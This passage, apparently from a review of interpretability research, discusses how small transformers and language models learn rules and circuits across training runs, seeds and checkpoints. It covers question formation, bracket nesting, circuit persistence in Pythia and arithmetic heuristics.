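An intervention may also change more than its target. Singh and colleagues found that making one first-layer head attend to the previous token had little effect on the loss curve, but making all of them do so slowed learning severely. They suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying and could no longer do so. When they supplied the whole recording step, they also kept the records separate from the original tokens, which made the remaining task somewhat easier. A normal network adds the two together. Freezing a layer, as in the cube task, is even less precise because it stops everything the layer would have learned.

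The penalty on syntactic attention has a similar weakness. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention between nearby words that is unrelated to grammar. A control could apply an equally strong penalty to attention between unlinked words at the same distances. If the control harmed the model's grammatical ability much less, the case for syntactic attention would be stronger.

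A test of whether function-vector heads need an induction stage would face the same difficulty. Suppose researchers penalised induction-like attention throughout training and no function-vector heads formed. Induction might be a necessary step, or the penalty might have suppressed function-vector heads directly, since they also have fairly high induction scores. Removing the penalty partway through training would be more informative. If function-vector heads then formed without first behaving like induction heads, the induction stage would not be necessary. If they formed only after an induction stage, that would support the idea that they grow out of induction heads, though both could still depend on some earlier change that the penalty had delayed.

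## Whether findings hold across training runs and in language models

Researchers can retrain a small network many times under changed conditions, but for a large language model they usually have the record of one training run at most. How well findings from that record apply to another run, or to a larger model, depends on how much runs differ. Grammar is a good subject for studying this variation because small transformers can learn a simplified English from scratch, and researchers can write down in advance the rules the networks might learn.

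### Two rules for asking a question

"My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front: "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" At least two rules pick "does" here. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it appears.

The word-order and hierarchical rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first auxiliary is "doesn't", which belongs to the clause about singing, so the word-order rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" If the training data contains only sentences on which the rules agree, both rules fit it perfectly, and testing the network on sentences like this one shows which rule it follows.

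In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers this way, with 50 seeds for each training set. Every training question fitted both rules. The training sets could also include statements to copy word for word. Copying moves no words, so these statements could include centre-embedded ones, in which a clause such as "who doesn't sing" interrupts the main clause.

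All the networks formed the familiar kind of question perfectly. None of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule when training included no centre-embedded statements, but most did when all the statements were centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the distance between a verb and its subject. In simpler statements the two are usually close, so a network can predict the verb from the neighbouring words. An embedded clause separates "unicorn" from "does", and a network can then predict the verb more efficiently by representing the structure of the sentence. The composition of the training data is therefore evidence about which rule a network has learned, even though the relevant sentences belong to a different task.

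### Runs that never settle

The researchers also mixed the two kinds of statement and tested each network on the unfamiliar questions every 2,000 steps. To measure how unsteady a run was, they used its total variation:

TV = average of |accuracy at this checkpoint − accuracy at the previous one|

A network that climbs steadily from 0 to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a TV of about 0.007, while one that swings between 30% and 70% has a TV of 0.4. The runs with low TV ended at either 0% or 100%, so they followed one of the two rules consistently. The others ended in between. When a tenth of the statements were of the simpler kind, some steady runs ended at 0% and others at 100%, although they differed only in their seed.

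Loss and accuracy on familiar questions were steady and nearly the same for every seed, so they showed none of this. In an unsteady run, even accuracy on unfamiliar questions at one checkpoint is a poor predictor of accuracy at the next.

Training can also be steady when a network has not learned a general rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of sentence structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than 5, training was steady, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With about 5 to 20, many runs were unsteady. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule for all structures.

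These results also explain why earlier research found that networks adopt the hierarchical rule long after they have mastered the familiar questions. Qin and colleagues attribute the delay to competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. Without this competition, their networks learned one rule or the other directly. The training record of a network that follows the hierarchical rule may therefore show this delay or not, depending on what else was in the training data.

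### What an average over seeds hides

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) extended the question task to 80 seeds per setting and varied the size of the network. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on the unfamiliar questions. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer networks scored 100% and the rest 0%, both sizes would average about 70%, even though no six-layer network scored close to that.

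Variation between training runs can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the proportion of successful networks rose more gradually, apart from one jump between two and three layers. A researcher who trained one network per size could see either smooth or sudden improvement, depending on which cluster each network fell into.

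The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so the choice of score does not explain them. This limits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that sudden abilities come from that choice, at least for tasks like these. The clusters also appeared at sizes well below those at which most networks succeeded. Some networks with three layers or two attention heads per layer could already do the longer sums, so the size at which a single run first succeeds may be much larger than the size the task requires.

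Training a large language model 80 times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues retrained part of an existing one. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with about half a billion parameters, with random values. They then trained the model further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up a tenth of the data, the 80 versions again formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. With the same data, versions of a model three times as large formed only the higher cluster.

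This is weaker evidence about complete training runs, because all 80 versions shared most of their starting parameters. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the clusters mainly separate models that had relearned to answer in the required format from those that had not. Still, the experiment shows that loss curves can fail to reveal a division in what models can do, because the training losses of the 80 versions formed a single smooth cluster.

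The number of score clusters also need not match the number of mechanisms. In the permutation task, both kinds of network could do well on familiar lists, so a plot of their final scores might show one cluster despite the two mechanisms.

### Predicting the rule from attention

If the training record does not identify the rule, the finished network's internal states may. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether these states on familiar inputs reveal how a network will treat unfamiliar ones. (This Li is not the Li of the permutation experiments.) They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. A string is properly nested if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.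 The incorrect strings in training always had unequal numbers, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the number of opening and closing brackets.

The test strings had equal numbers in the wrong order, such as

( ) ) (

A network that counts accepts this string, while one that checks the nesting rejects it. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every test string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the other 176 fell in between. Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing, but many of these networks seem to have followed neither rule consistently.

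In the example, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the third position, and Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of the string, separated violations from all other positions by giving violations either more or less attention. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions. A network that only counts brackets has no obvious use for such a head.

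Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the test strings. However, 32% of all the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

To test predictions on networks left out of the analysis, the researchers calculated how often a method ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that does not, where random guessing scores 0.5.

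| Information used for the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the researchers had already seen other networks with the same settings, the settings alone predicted better than anything inside the network. When the settings were new, they were almost useless for prediction, but the attention patterns still helped. This is a good reason to look inside a network whose training differs from anything studied before.

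The researchers also examined 79 networks that formed English questions, looking for heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary just before the network starts the question. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did so, which makes the head informative but far from decisive. One reason may be that the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every familiar sentence, so a head that simply finds the first auxiliary would look the same there.

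### A pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads help a network check brackets by making every head in the network spread its attention evenly, which removes any tracking of violations. The effect depended on the type of head, as judged by its behaviour on the test strings. Networks with heads that always attended to violations became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect. Networks with heads that attended to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise attended to the other positions, became better at rejecting badly nested strings.

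Heads of the second type were therefore a sign of the nesting rule but interfered with it. Removing heads one at a time, or replacing their attention with its average, gave similar results. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are by-products of learning the rule, or that they work on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. In the question-forming networks, removing the relevant heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

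Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour is worthwhile whether or not the pattern used for the prediction helps cause that behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know when a network will fail. But such predictions, like those from learning curves, do not identify a mechanism, and they require a population of comparable networks in which to find the correlation.

Ablation results on familiar strings can also mislead here. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only these might have concluded that the attention patterns did not matter. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). One possible reason is that spare circuits take over on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others.

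### Leftovers of early training

Some of the bracket networks gave answers that neither rule explains. Of the 30 networks with one layer and no weight decay, 18 accepted the test strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This heuristic would be 75% accurate on familiar strings, because it would accept all the correct ones and about half of the incorrect ones. But these networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they must have used a more accurate method there.

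Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is a leftover from early training, which the network learned to override on familiar strings but not on others. Their evidence comes partly from the training records, in which other one-layer networks seemed to judge by the first bracket before they settled on counting. Weight decay should remove parts that no longer help, and no one-layer network trained with weight decay kept the heuristic.

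However, Li and colleagues could check individual answers at only five checkpoints. Elsewhere they had to infer the heuristic from an accuracy near 55%, which is about what it gives on the test strings. But networks with two or three layers also passed through this range, and when the researchers checked their individual answers, those networks were not using the first bracket. Nobody has located the circuit behind the heuristic either, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

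Ablating a structure, such as a neuron that responds to only one output class, at a series of checkpoints can test whether it is left over from earlier in training. If ablation does serious damage to the network's performance early in training and none later, the network once depended on the structure but no longer does.

The bracket networks show that this test also needs unfamiliar inputs, because a heuristic left over from earlier in training can have no effect on familiar strings but still determine the network's answer on others. An early stage can therefore be useful evidence about the finished network, even if the network has since changed. It suggests a heuristic that may return on unusual inputs, and researchers can check for it by writing inputs on which it gives the wrong answer.

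### An early order that language models share

Training runs also have much in common. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested checkpoints of the Pythia language models on two kinds of artificial text. In unigram text, each token appears as often as it does in the training data, regardless of its neighbours. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it.

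The models' loss on these artificial texts first fell, then rose, and finally fell to a new low. The first fall is expected if a model learns how common each token is, and then which tokens follow which. The loss then rises because the model comes to rely on longer patterns, which real text contains but the artificial text lacks. Belrose and colleagues attribute the final fall to in-context learning, which lets the model adapt to the artificial text as it reads. The model therefore predicts the artificial text well at two points in training, for different reasons.

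Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order for more complex patterns, such as interactions between words. In "not bad", the two words together affect what is likely to follow in a way that neither does alone. The researchers made artificial versions of a collection of Wikipedia articles, with a different limit for each version on how many tokens could interact. They then trained an ordinary transformer on the real articles. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss was similar on all the versions. After about 60, it had stopped improving on the versions with only simple interactions but was still improving on those with more complex ones.

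With a synthetic language, researchers can calculate the loss for each stage in advance. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used random grammars in which symbols expand into pairs or triples of other symbols. The transformers had to predict the last token of a sentence. Their loss first levelled off near the values for a predictor that uses only the last few tokens, then near lower values that require knowledge of the hidden sentence structure. Probes found the corresponding parts of that structure in the networks' internal states. This is stronger evidence than a plateau alone, although a probe cannot show how the network uses the information.

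A learning order that every model follows can't be used to tell one model from another. If all networks learn single-token frequencies first and then pairs, whether they end up with the word-order rule or the hierarchical one, then seeing this order doesn't change the odds between the two rules.

The shared order can still help explain training in general, and a model that departed from it would be worth investigating. But to tell two mechanisms apart, a researcher needs a part of the record where the mechanisms are likely to differ.

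### Circuits that outlast their parts

A language model may train for a very long time after these early stages, and a circuit found at one checkpoint may not exist at the next. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked four simple abilities in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. They looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

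They studied one ability in most detail. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". The circuit in the finished models works roughly as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads pass this information on and steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

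In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head, which had helped the model continue sequences such as numbers or days, lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. The model's performance hardly changed.

To find out whether the procedure itself had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the heads that ought to carry it out:

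importance = effect of ablating those heads / effect of ablating every component that could affect the step

The values were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. Models of different sizes used much the same steps, although Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others used to detect the repeated name.

This is good evidence that a procedure can persist while its parts change. The level of description matters because an account that names particular heads would have been wrong after 30 billion tokens, even though the three steps above still applied. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that different heads had taken over.

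These findings may not generalise far. Like the restricted loss for modular addition, these measures are based on the circuit in the finished model. They show that the circuit's steps were already important at earlier checkpoints, but they could miss a different procedure that worked alongside them. All the Pythia models learned from the same data, which may be why abilities and heads appeared after similar numbers of tokens in small and large models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, could behave differently.

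### Arithmetic from many small rules

Arithmetic problems can be solved in many ways, and language models seem to use a collection of simple rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, analysed how four language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved short problems such as 226 − 68. In the model they describe in most detail, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the right answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely.

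Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of answers that end in 8 and a third raises the logits of answers below 165 (both are invented for this example). Only 158 meets all three neurons' conditions, so it gets the highest logit, although no neuron has subtracted 68 from 226. Nikankin and colleagues call a collection of such rules a "bag of heuristics".

They then asked whether this collection had replaced an earlier mechanism, as the Clock mechanism replaces memorised answers in grokking, and report that it had not. Heuristic neurons were present throughout training and gradually came to resemble those in the finished model. Even at early checkpoints, these neurons accounted for most of the model's correct answers. A rise in arithmetic accuracy may therefore come from more and better heuristics of the same kind, rather than a switch to a different procedure.

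How one describes the result again depends on the level of detail. In the approximate Chinese-remainder account of modular addition, each neuron also supports a set of answers, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. McCracken and colleagues call this a single algorithm. Their account predicts which sets a network will use, whereas Nikankin and colleagues identified their types of heuristic by looking at the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues also tested only sums that the models got right, with numbers short enough to be single tokens. A model that writes out a long calculation step by step may do something different.

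### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the evidence from checkpoints comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. The networks that formed questions had about 19 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, though they measured performance in models of up to 12 billion. Nikankin and colleagues studied a larger model, but only after training.

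The main obstacle is access to intermediate checkpoints. Public suites such as Pythia and OLMo include them, but the companies that train the most capable models mostly do not publish theirs. Even when a model's weights are released, the release usually contains only the final ones. Outside researchers can look for circuits in such a model, but they cannot see when those circuits formed or what came before them.

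A smaller model is an imperfect substitute for the missing record. The results on names suggest that it can be informative about simple abilities. But in the question task, six-layer networks split into two groups and three-layer networks did not, so studying the smaller networks would not have revealed the choice between rules. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which a model's own early checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which training texts the model would memorise. If this holds for other properties, developers who have the checkpoints are in a much better position to predict them than anyone else.

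Even the developers of the leading models may have only one full-sized run of each, in which case they cannot directly measure how much the outcome depends on the seed. After learning from text, these models also go through other training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions. Tigges and colleagues did not study this later training. In Pythia, some heads in a circuit took over from others even during ordinary training on the same data, so there is little reason to assume that a circuit will keep the same parts after the training method changes.
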